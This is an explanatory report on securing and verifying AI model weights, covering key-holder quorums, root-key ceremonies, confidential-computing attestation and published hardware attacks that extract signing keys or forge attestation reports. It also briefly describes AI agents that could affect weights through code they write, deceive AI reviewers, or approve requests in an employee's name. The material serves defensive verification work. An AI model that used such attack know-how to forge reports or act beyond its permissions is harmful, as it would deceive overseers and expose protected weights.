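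A quorum of three or even ten gives no protection against a government when all the holders are on its territory, because it can order every one of them to cooperate. This matters little to a domestic regulator, who mainly wants to know whether one rogue employee could steal the weights. For a rival state, it is the main weakness of any quorum made up only of the other side's citizens.

### Two-person rules in the SL5 Standard

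The SL5 Standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations and two people to be present in sensitive rooms. Under requirement AC-3(2), each organisation lists the actions that need two approvals, with emphasis on those involving its most sensitive models or the keys to them. At least one approver of any operation on the weights must be a custodian, a person at the highest of the draft standard's five clearance levels.

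Another requirement, PE-2(3), covers the hardened areas that contain the protected systems. Only people with the custodian clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must continuously escort everyone else, including suppliers and staff one clearance level below, and the organisation logs what the escorted people do.

Thiergart and colleagues justify the two approvals partly on the grounds that they consider private vetting too weak to rely on against sophisticated adversaries. Companies can use only the sources that the law opens to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they also lack governments' access to classified threat information. A second approver partly makes up for this, because an adversary's agent who passes vetting still cannot act alone. The draft leaves open whether vetting for SL5 will need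 government help.

AC-3(2) lets developers enforce the rule with either a cryptographically divided key or an approval workflow. The difference matters a lot to a verifier because one administrator may be able to change a workflow. A verifier can't tell which method a developer uses just from its claim to comply with AC-3(2).

The government catalogue that the draft builds on suggests rotating approvers to reduce collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two people to build the trust they need to steal together, but it also lets more people serve as approvers. If the same two people always approve, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are is 0.01%. With ten approvers, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 0.43%. If a random pair serves each week, any two corrupt approvers have a 69% chance of serving together within a year. Rotation therefore works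 better against staff who become corrupt through working together than against agents who were already corrupt when they joined.

*Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, an entry in the Secure Controls Framework's catalogue of security measures, requires two people with separate cards, keys or PINs to open a highly sensitive area. An inspector should test whether one person carrying both cards can open the door. Even a lock that detects this does not ensure that the second person stays or watches what the first one does.

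### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

One of the most openly documented quorums protects a cryptographic key used in the internet's naming system. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can recognise forged answers. These signatures form a chain that ends in a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key as part of a set of functions known as IANA. IANA's public *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), now in its eighth edition, sets out the rules for protecting the key.

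According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, there are usually four ceremonies a year. At a typical one, the participants use the root key to sign the working keys for a three-month period, and the working keys then sign the actual records. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the company that maintains the records, sends IANA a file with the public keys to sign.
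2. ICANN and Verisign staff meet in the ceremony room with external auditors and volunteers from the internet community. Some of the volunteers serve as crypto officers.
3. Two safe controllers open two safes, one of which contains deposit boxes with the officers' smart cards. Each box needs two keys, one from the ceremony administrator and one from the officer.
4. Three officers take out their cards. Any three of the seven cards activate the HSM.
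5. The HSM signs the working keys. IANA publishes the script, the audit logs and photographs.

CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) gives Verisign's account of the first two steps, and Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* describes the safes and cards. Access to the building follows similar rules. A draft procedure in Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010) let the administrator enter the outer three security zones alone but required an internal witness for the next two.

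If each of the seven officers had a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.003%. But three corrupt officers could not use the HSM by themselves, because their cards are in deposit boxes inside ICANN's safe. ICANN's staff do not have the officers' keys to the boxes, and if they drilled the boxes open, the officers would probably notice at the next ceremony. Secretly misusing the key would therefore require people from both groups, who have different employers and loyalties. The officers also change over time. The February 2025 agenda included replacing two officers at the western site.

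Other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, which gives the root key the kind of second access route that RAND would forbid at SL5. A recovery system is easier to justify here because losing the root key would cause trouble for the whole internet. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also covers the rest of a key's life, including setting up and retiring HSMs and destroying private keys. A verifier would want to witness all of these steps, since requiring a quorum for everyday use doesn't protect the key if one person can take home an old HSM that still holds it.

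BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* warns that "ritual can imitate control". Solemn language and restricted rooms can inspire confidence even if one person still has all the power or nobody can check the result. Anyone can check the result of a root-key ceremony by comparing its public signatures with the known key. Outsiders have no such test for a ceremony that decrypts model weights, because the model then runs inside a building and its answers do not show whether someone also copied the weights.

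### What a witness at an AI developer could check

An inspector would learn most by being present when the key is created. If a key is several years old, there is little chance of confirming that no second copy exists. At its creation, the inspector can watch an HSM generate the key, confirm that the device's settings forbid exporting it, and count the cards as the holders take them. A developer that already has a key can create a new one in front of the inspector and re-encrypt the weights with it. This does not protect older copies of the weights, whether unencrypted or encrypted under the old key.

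The inspector can also check that the HSM is certified. Laboratories test such devices against published standards, notably the American FIPS 140-3. A certificate covers a model and its software version, so the inspector has to compare both with the device in the room. The certificate does not show whether someone altered that device on its way from the factory.

A rival state may not trust the manufacturer or the certificate. RAND cites the Swiss company Crypto AG, which American and German intelligence secretly bought. Dozens of countries relied on its cipher machines for decades while the CIA read their messages. RAND also mentions reports that the American National Security Agency put a backdoor into a standard method of generating random numbers. A rigged generator would be especially hard to detect at a ceremony, because its keys look random to everyone except the person who can predict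 them. Each side could therefore contribute its own random number, and the HSM could combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side's number is, though both sides still have to trust the HSM to combine them honestly.

The inspector can then test the quorum by asking two cardholders to activate an HSM that should need three. If activation fails with two and works with three, the inspector has confirmed the rule for that device and that set of cards.

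Between visits, the verifier has to rely on a log. A log is tamper-evident if every entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so every later entry stops matching. But the developer could rewrite every entry from that point on without detection, unless an outsider has already recorded a later hash. A verifier who collects the latest hash every day can limit undetected changes to about one day's entries. At SL4, RAND also asks for hardware protection of monitoring logs.

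Such a log shows that the recorded approvals have not changed, but not that staff recorded every approval. An HSM that counts each use of the key could help, because the count should equal the number of entries. The verifier needs to see only the hash and the count. Names would help a spy, who starts by looking for people with access and a weakness he can exploit. A developer could identify card holders by number instead, but then one person might hold several cards. An inspector at the ceremony can at least check that ten cards went to ten different people.

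### What stays out of sight

If three holders privately agree to steal the weights, their approvals look the same as honest ones. A stolen card or password also leaves a normal log entry. An approval workflow on office computers is particularly vulnerable, because an intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops can supply both approvals. Cards kept in a safe until a ceremony are much harder to steal unnoticed, but they are more practical for a key used four times a year than for one needed every day.

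The holders may also approve requests without reading them. A holder who handles 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. An inspector can partly measure this by submitting clearly improper but harmless requests. If the holders reject all 50 in a random sample, the inspector can be 95% confident that they would approve fewer than about 6% of similar requests. This works only if the holders can't recognise the tests, so the developer's management would have to keep the tests secret. RAND's SL4 measures include occasional integrity tests of employees, which could be combined with these trials.

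Administrators can sometimes change the software that enforces a rule requiring several people's consent. Requirement CM-5(4) in the American government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, addresses this by calling for two people to approve and carry out changes to selected parts of a system, both with enough expertise to judge whether the change is correct. The developer then has to apply the same rule to the tool that enforces it, and to anyone who can restore an older version of that tool from a backup. RAND adds that systems with multi-party authorisation commonly have an emergency route for urgent access, which may get less attention than the normal one. An inspector should ask how staff would get in when nobody is available to approve access.

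The quorum may not cover other copies of the weights. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the weights, and a researcher may have made a temporary copy and forgotten it. RAND lists such copies among the ways to get around a well-defended system.

The largest gap is that a model has to be decrypted before it can run. The SL5 draft notes this and asks for tamper protection wherever sensitive data is unencrypted. Once three holders have released the key, a thief who has broken into the machines can read the weights from memory without their consent. The quorum therefore protects stored and transported copies, such as drives carrying weights between sites, much better than it protects a model that is serving customers.

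A large service also starts machines too often to hold a ceremony each time. The holders could instead approve a list of software versions, and an automatic system could release the key only to machines that attest to running one of them. The holders then consent to the rules for releasing the key, and the protection depends on whether the attestation is sound.

### When AI agents write or approve code

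An AI agent that writes code for the weight enclave can affect the weights without holding a key. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that models used inside a company amplify traditional insider threats. Under the SL5 draft, AI-written experiments that run outside the enclaves can skip full human review. Human consent matters most when code is signed for entry into an enclave, because whoever signs it decides what runs alongside the weights.

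Developers may want AI systems to do this review too, since they can read far more code than people can. But two copies of one model are not independent approvers, because they have the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. An input that deceives one will probably deceive the other, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain patterns designed to compromise AI-based review. In the earlier calculation, ten copies of one model would be closer to one key holder than to ten.

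If two human approvers both read only an AI system's summary of a change, the system effectively makes the decision alone. Secure Controls Framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Separate Verification* addresses this by requiring at least two competent, trained people to confirm AI-generated evidence before an organisation acts on it. A verifier can check that a developer has adopted such a rule, and could plant flawed code with a reassuring summary to test whether the approvers examine the code itself.

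An agent that can use an employee's computer may also be able to approve requests in his name. A physical card or button that only a person can operate would prevent this, but an agent could still persuade the employee to use it.

### A share for the verifier

A verifier could hold part of the key, so that the quorum has at least one member whom neither the developer nor its government can command. Volunteers already play a similar role for the internet's root key, but they and ICANN both want that key to stay safe, whereas two rival states would each have reasons to hope that the other's model becomes unavailable.

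If the verifier is an eleventh shareholder and any three holders can decrypt the weights, three of the developer's employees can still do so without the verifier knowing. If the verifier has to be one of the three, a hostile verifier needs only two corrupt employees. In the illustration with ten employees, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 0.43%, compared with 0.011% for at least three.

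It is safer to split the key into two halves, so that using the key requires both and one half alone reveals nothing about it. The verifier holds one half, and the developer divides the other among its ten employees so that any three of them together can use it. A hostile verifier then still needs three corrupt employees, and the employees cannot use the key without the verifier.

With this arrangement, the verifier would know each time someone used the key to decrypt the protected copy. It would not know about copies the developer never encrypted, or about weights taken from the memory of a running machine. A government that seized the data centre while the model was running would not need the verifier's half until the machines restarted.

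The verifier could sign the log instead. The developer would send the latest hash and the HSM's count, and the verifier would return a signature that fixes the record up to that point. This can reveal an unexplained use of the key soon afterwards, but cannot prevent it. If the HSM works only with a fresh signature from the verifier, the countersignature can prevent secret use, but it also gives the verifier a veto, as holding half of the key would.

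A state may well refuse to give a rival such a veto. If its hospitals, companies or armed forces depend on the model, the rival could withhold consent during a crisis and blame a technical fault. Even an honest verifier would have to be available at any hour in case a machine failed. A domestic regulator could more plausibly hold half a key, since courts could overrule an unreasonable refusal, but the regulator might not want responsibility for a commercial service going down.

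Adding a neutral country would weaken the rival's veto. The host government, the rival and the neutral country could each hold a share of the verifier's half, with any two shares enough to rebuild it. The host would need only one of the other two to agree, so the rival could not block it alone. But the rival would have to trust the neutral country not to help the host in secret. Any arrangement that might lock a government out of its own model also gives it a reason to keep an undeclared copy.

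## What does confidential-computing attestation prove, and can it be forged?

If key holders approve a list of software versions and let an automatic system release the weight key, that system needs a way to recognise a machine running an approved version. Attestation provides this. It depends on confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model is running. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts whatever the TEE writes to the memory chips, and stops the rest of the machine's software, including the operating system, from reading the TEE's data.

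*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version of confidential computing, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). A small separate processor on the same chip, the Secure Processor, starts before the main cores and gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. Whoever manages the server can still pause or delete a virtual machine but cannot read its memory. Intel sells two equivalents, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines.

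An outsider cannot tell remotely whether a server has this protection, so they need evidence that it is on and that the expected software is running inside it.

### From power-on to a signed report

The details differ between manufacturers, but a typical attestation works like this:

1. The machine starts from code that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each piece of code computes the hash of the next piece before running it, a procedure called measured boot.
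2. The chip adds each hash to a running record, which software can extend but not rewrite.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the record and the challenge into a report and signs it. The signing key derives from values that the manufacturer burned into tiny fuses on the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's root certificate, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

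The running record follows a simple rule:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component)

An intruder who has loaded a malicious component cannot bring the record back to its expected value, because he would have to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, which is beyond any known computing power. The challenge stops him from replaying a report that the machine signed before he broke in.

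The challenge shows only that the signature is recent. AMD's Secure Processor measures the virtual machine's contents at launch, so the hash doesn't reflect later changes. If an intruder exploits a bug an hour later, the next report will contain a fresh challenge and the same hash.

A report that passes every check proves that someone holding a certified key signed it after receiving the challenge. To conclude that an approved program is running in a TEE, the verifier must also assume that the key has never left the chip and that the chip's firmware measures honestly.

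AI servers need at least two reports, because the model runs on AI chips (also called accelerators or GPUs) and an ordinary processor manages them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers a server that combines Intel's TDX with Nvidia's chips. The verifier checks Intel's report on the virtual machine and Nvidia's report on the AI chip. The AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the chain of evidence passes validation. The links between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips, are also encrypted.

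### Releasing the weight key

Attestation controls access to a model's weights when the developer encrypts them and gives the key only to machines that pass. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a reference design of this kind. It covers running a trained model on machines operated by someone the developer does not trust, such as a cloud provider.

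The developer keeps the weight key in a key management service. When a TEE starts, it creates a temporary key pair and sends the service an attestation report that includes the public key. The service checks the report, then sends back the weight key encrypted with that public key. Only this TEE can decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves it.

Anyone who can edit the key-release service's list of accepted hashes can add their own program's hash and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service. A cloud provider's built-in service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can gain access with one edit. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, which takes careful engineering, or inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. They interpret RAND's top two security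 levels, SL4 and SL5, as requiring the last option.

An outside verifier has another reason to prefer that option. An inspected party that runs the service on an ordinary machine can change the list after the inspector leaves. If the service instead runs in a TEE and the list is part of its measured code, changing the list also changes the service's hash. The developer will still need to update its software, so the verifier should ask who can move the key to a new version, and could require several people to approve the move.

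The developer must also remove the hashes of program versions with known security flaws from the approved list. Otherwise, a thief can start a flawed version on genuine hardware, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to read the weights. The key-release service must also refuse any TEE running in debug mode, which lets an operator watch what happens inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every release of the key and, for particularly risky models, suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A verifier could compare the number of releases with the number of machines the developer says it started.

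The design allows a developer to keep the encrypted weights in ordinary storage with weaker protection. This weakens an egress cap, because a thief who has copied the encrypted weights from that storage needs to get only the small key past the cap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief may keep an encrypted copy for years until they find a way to decrypt it. A developer that relies on a cap should also keep the encrypted copies behind it.

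The weights also existed before anyone encrypted them, so an inspector who confirms that the key goes only to attested machines still doesn't know whether someone kept an unencrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted originals once the protected copy is ready. Their design covers only the running of finished models. A stricter alternative is to train the model inside a TEE, so that even the developer never holds readable weights.

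### Showing that the approved program does not leak

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Asad and colleagues point out that a program with a backdoor will pass attestation if its hash is on the verifier's list. Somebody therefore has to examine the program and confirm that it does nothing with the weights except run the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the program's source code. The program can be public because it is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. The model's weights and architecture arrive separately, encrypted. The same loader can then serve many models with few changes, which reduces the work of reviewing it.

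Readers of the source code also need to know that the running program came from it. A compiler translates source code into the file that a machine runs, and a dishonest or hacked builder could add something during this step. Reproducible builds solve this problem by ensuring that anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets an identical file. A verifier can then build the program, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Ordinary builds often produce different files for trivial reasons, such as a tool that writes the current time into the file.

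If a developer cannot make its builds reproducible, an expert can use analysis software to compare the compiled file with the source, but this takes more judgement. Reproducible builds suit rival states because neither side has to trust the other's build machine. However, they do not detect a compromised compiler that both sides use, since both would produce the same bad file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the build tools vetted as well. They also recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs, because operating systems and machine-learning libraries bring in large amounts of other people's code.

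A general-purpose loader runs whatever calculations the architecture file specifies, so if it accepts any file, it could run a "model" that outputs pieces of the weights. Reviewers would need to confirm that the loader rejects such files, or the attestation report would also need to include the architecture file's hash.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in June 2024, handles requests from iPhones and other devices that need larger AI models than they can run themselves. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software version appears in a public log can read it. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove them unnoticed. It publishes the software images of its production releases for researchers to examine, along with the source code of some security-critical parts.

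Apple designed its system to protect users' requests, not model weights, but a developer could use the same kind of log for weights. If the key service released the weight key only to programs on a public log, a verifier would have a permanent list of every program that could have received it. Researchers would still have to check those programs for leaks, which is harder with compiled files than with source code. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so outsiders depend on it for the hardware evidence.

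A frontier developer may refuse to publish its code because it contains valuable techniques for running models quickly. It could instead let a trusted reviewer read the source on its premises, build the program and sign the resulting hash. A domestic regulator could appoint the reviewer. Two rival states would probably each want their own reviewer, and both reviewers should get the same hash.

### What current AI chips lack

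In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate their memory and check their code. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore expose weights on an Nvidia chip even when that chip works as designed. Commercial threat models also leave out physical attacks.

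The remaining gap is composition attacks, in which a thief combines permitted operations to send data out. An AI chip must copy blocks of memory, do arithmetic on them and write out results. Each operation will pass a check if it comes from approved code, but a particular sequence of them could write the weights to the place where answers normally go. A verifier who approved each operation separately would not notice this.

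In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the AI chip decides which parts of its memory the host machine can reach, so the host's ordinary processor no longer has to be trustworthy. The chip's firmware also attests to the sequence of tasks, so a verifier could approve a sequence that loads a model, runs it and encrypts the answer, and reject the same sequence with an extra copying step. The design would address two of the three gaps. Thiergart and colleagues call it promising but do not say it resists physical attack.

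They also suggest limiting the chip to a few large programs, called fused kernels, each of which performs many operations as a single unit. Reviewers would check that the kernels cannot leak data individually or in combination. A developer could set this limit without the chip maker's help, though it would take more engineering work. It would also suit an outside verifier, who would read a few programs instead of a long list of operations and all their possible orders.

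Better hardware will take years because makers must add security features before a chip goes into production. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to require these features in purchase contracts and to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery. The tests check that the host cannot read the chip's memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the firmware rejects unsigned code. An inspector could attend the tests. Passing would show that the features work under normal conditions, but not that they withstand an attack by someone who attaches a device to the circuit board.

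### Published attacks

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, hardware placed between a server's memory and its processor. Two more weaknesses in AMD's protection became public in 2026.

| Attack | Protection affected | What the attacker needs | Effect on signing keys or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Intel accepts that it can expose SGX attestation keys |
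| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and under $1,000 of second-hand equipment | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Extracted Intel attestation keys; on AMD, extracted keys belonging to a program inside the TEE |
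| FABRICKED (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software; no physical access | Forged AMD attestation reports |
| Secure Processor flaw (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on several generations of server chips | Physical access | Could let an attacker run his own code on the processor that signs reports |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and exploits a hardware weakness that software cannot easily fix. The university names data-centre maintenance staff and governments as possible attackers. The software fixes that Intel and AMD released for BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024, did not stop Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now common in servers.

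The WireTap attack, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke the mechanism SGX machines use to prove what they are running, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes (SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*).

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) has the most serious consequences for AI. The researchers extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With a stolen key, they could sign reports for software that had no TEE protection. They then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's check while their AI programs ran unprotected. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of attack.

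A verifier in that last experiment could have followed all five steps correctly and still accepted the machine, because the signature was valid, the certificates led back to Intel and Nvidia, and the hashes matched. The verifier would have wrongly assumed that the key was still inside the chip.

Chuang and colleagues defeated a feature of AMD's newest servers that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the software that manages the server. They extracted signing keys that belonged to a program in the TEE, but they did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. An intruder who can extract a program's keys may also be able to take the key that decrypts the weights, and would then not need to forge a report.

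Intel and AMD have not disputed the results, but both say physical attacks are outside what their products promise to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected and keeps to its earlier position. Intel does not plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, but it accepts that both methods can expose SGX attestation keys. It says an optional memory-integrity mode on some newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from a group that included Battering RAM's first author.

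As Asad and colleagues argue, the companies' position is consistent with what the companies had published. A customer who rents a server from a large cloud provider mainly fears hackers and rogue administrators, and relies on the provider's guards to keep out anyone who would tamper with the hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, the weakness also exists partly because chip makers gave up stronger memory encryption when they raised protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change this on existing processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

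AMD has nevertheless begun to defend against some physical attacks. Its firmware now checks for signs of a BadRAM-style attack when a server starts and records in the attestation report that the check took place. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin of 11 August, covers the flaw in the Secure Processor. AMD called this attack out of scope too, but had already released fixes between November 2025 and April 2026. For EPYC server processors, though not the embedded ones, the bulletin lists a status bit beside each fixed version, which should let a verifier reject unpatched servers.

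*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack that is harder for AMD to excuse because it needs no physical access. Someone who controls a server's software can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack works through the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model explicitly treats as untrusted because cloud providers control it (Tom's Hardware). Asad and colleagues mention an older case in which researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP chips. Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with an update, but verifiers then have to require the repaired version and stop trusting any key that might have leaked.

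### When the inspected party owns the machine

Asad and colleagues describe an odd split in a cloud customer's trust. The customer doesn't trust the provider to run the server's software but does trust it not to tamper with the hardware. This makes some sense for a cloud provider, which would lose its business if customers caught its technicians attaching devices to the servers. It makes little sense when a developer or government is suspected of breaking an agreement, because the suspect would own the servers, choose the technicians and decide who enters the room.

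TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes. A burglar would need a second break-in to compromise it, but the servers' owner can install any operating system it likes. The owner can also work slowly, ruin a few servers while practising, and remove the device before the inspectors arrive.

The owner already has the weights, so it would forge a report to deceive the verifier, not to steal them. A state that has agreed to run a model only with certain safety checks could present forged reports showing the approved software while running other software. A developer could claim that the weights exist only inside TEEs while keeping a readable copy on an ordinary server. The physical attacks therefore matter most under a treaty, where the party being inspected is the one suspected of cheating.

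For a domestic auditor worried about insiders, the likely attacker is a technician with a few minutes alone beside a server. Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for him, because he can no longer copy the memory through software and has to bring hardware into a guarded building. Locked racks and the two-person rule for sensitive rooms make it even harder.

Research designs tend to make the same assumptions as commercial systems. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a method for attesting to properties of large AI models, such as how they were trained or tested. A verifier could learn more from this than from a hash of the loader. But the paper assumes that Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy, and its threat model excludes interposers and the physical swapping of AI chips, though an inspected party that owns the machine could do either.

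### Undeclared machines and distrusted chip makers

Attestation provides no evidence about machines that never request a key. If a developer presents 1,000 servers and all of them pass, the verifier still can't tell whether the developer has another, unconnected server that holds a copy of the weights. Attested key release restricts use of the encrypted copy, but an unencrypted copy can run on any suitable machine without a key.

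Ordinary attestation also does not show where a machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points this out for Nvidia's version and proposes combining a chip's individual timing behaviour with its network location. Reply time can set a rough limit on how far away the machine is. Light travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the machine is at most about 100 km away. The time the chip takes to sign the report loosens this limit. And if the owner has extracted the signing key, a computer beside the verifier's equipment can sign the reply while the real work happens elsewhere.

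The other limit is that attestation depends on trusting the chip maker. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". The verifier must believe that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, has protected its root keys, and issues certificates only for genuine chips. Even without a hardware flaw, a dishonest maker could certify a key it had generated on an ordinary computer, and any report signed with that key would pass verification.

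A state might order a company to do this, and the CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG gives rivals reason to take the possibility seriously. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so Chinese inspectors checking an American developer would depend on companies that the US government can pressure. If American inspectors checked a Chinese developer that used the same chips, they might trust the reports, but their hosts would fear that the chips leaked secrets to Washington. With Huawei chips, the positions would be reversed. Each side wants a chip that the other cannot influence, so no single maker is likely to satisfy both.

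Forgery is less of a concern for a domestic regulator. An American auditor, for example, can reasonably assume that Intel will not forge certificates to help one AI company deceive its insurer.

### Possible remedies

The cheapest improvement is for the verifier to accept only chips on an approved list. If a key service gives the weight key to any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine, a thief can extract a signing key from a second-hand server and use it to pose as one of the developer's machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing processors known to be in physically secure places, and report that several blockchain services are adopting either such a list or a location check. Intel says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. With such a list, the thief has to tamper with a listed machine, which should be inside a guarded building.

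This does not deter an owner whose own machines are on the list. The verifier would have to examine each server before listing it, and then make sure that nobody opens it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute offers a partial model. Apple says it photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. An outside observer also monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. An international inspectorate could do the same with its own seals and photographs.

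Seals work fairly well against interposers because an interposer is a visible object in a known place. An inspector who opens the server has a good chance of finding one, which isn't true of a change to the trace chemicals in a chip. But the inspector has to look while the device is installed. The WireTap researchers needed 45 minutes to extract a key, after which they no longer needed the device. A check twice a year would probably miss an attack that lasted an afternoon, so the seals need to record any opening, and the verifier needs cameras or sensors that report immediately.

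Random inspection is as weak against this tampering as it is against a single hidden transmitter, because the owner may need to tamper with only one server. If the verifier accepts one key for the whole site, a single stolen key can be used to forge reports for any number of undeclared machines. The verifier can reduce the damage by tying each key to one declared server, then looking for a key in use in two places or a server that seems to do more work than it could.

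Repairs add to the inspectors' work because staff have to open servers to replace failed parts. A site with 200,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 25,000 servers. If half a percent need repairs each month, inspectors have to supervise 125 openings a month, or about four a day. Developers could leave broken servers sealed until a scheduled visit and keep spare machines to use in the meantime, which would leave some equipment idle.

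Requiring hardware from two makers adds less security than it may seem, because one weakness can defeat both. TEE.fail used the same kind of device against Intel and AMD. If each maker's attestation had a 10% chance of being forgeable over the life of an agreement, the chance that both were forgeable would be 1% if the risks were independent, but a shared weakness could bring it close to 10%. Nvidia servers already combine reports from two companies, and Chuang and colleagues passed the check by pairing a forged Intel report with a genuine Nvidia report from another machine, so two reports are useful only if both are tied firmly to the same physical server.

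Using chips from two makers helps more when the parties distrust the makers themselves. Each state could supply a chip that independently measures the server's start-up code, and the verifier would accept the server only if both chips produced the expected hashes, so neither side's manufacturer could forge a complete result alone. The inspected party could keep the foreign chip away from the weights, since the chip needs to see only the start-up code. But the foreign chip would not protect the memory that holds the weights, and the owner might show it one program and run another. The two sides would have to jointly inspect the wiring between the chips.

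Attestation is useful even if inspectors have to seal and watch the servers anyway. Seals and cameras can show that nobody opened a server, but not what software it is running, and developers change their software often. Attestation can check the software remotely every few minutes, without an inspector in the room and without exposing the weights. Physical protection makes the attestation reports believable, and the reports mean that inspectors don't have to examine the software in person. A treaty verifier would need both, but an auditor who trusts the company's physical security can get most of the benefit from attestation alone.

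### What a passed test establishes

A verifier may also meet products that claim to follow a standard for attested key release, such as the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for developers that hand their weights to customers who insist on using their own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works. A customer's machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The machine's attestation must combine that challenge, the hash of the running program and a temporary key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. It encrypts the weight key for that program only if everything matches the conditions the developer signed. The developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

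The release comes with a public suite of 91 tests in four levels. The suite uses synthetic certificates instead of ones from a chip maker, and it skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with a placeholder key. A laptop with no TEE can pass the whole suite, but passing is still evidence that the software makes the right decisions on the cases tested, such as refusing a key when the attestation evidence does not match. Those decisions matter because a key service that checks signatures wrongly can let in a malicious program even on sound hardware.

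OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. This is better evidence about hardware, but it comes from the company that wrote the standard and covers only machines that company chose. A developer still has to test the machine it plans to use. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Outsiders can repeat that comparison, and it supports the claim that the published source matches the distributed software. It does not show that the source is free of flaws, or that a customer's own program won't leak the weights once it has the key.

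Software tests cannot detect a stolen signing key, because a signature made with it is identical to a legitimate one. OPAQUE acknowledges this and points to the research on physical attacks. The limitation is especially serious for this standard because the customer it is supposed to restrain owns the server and can open it in private. A developer that hands over its weights on these terms still needs a reason to trust the building where they will run, such as a site inspection or a list of sealed machines.

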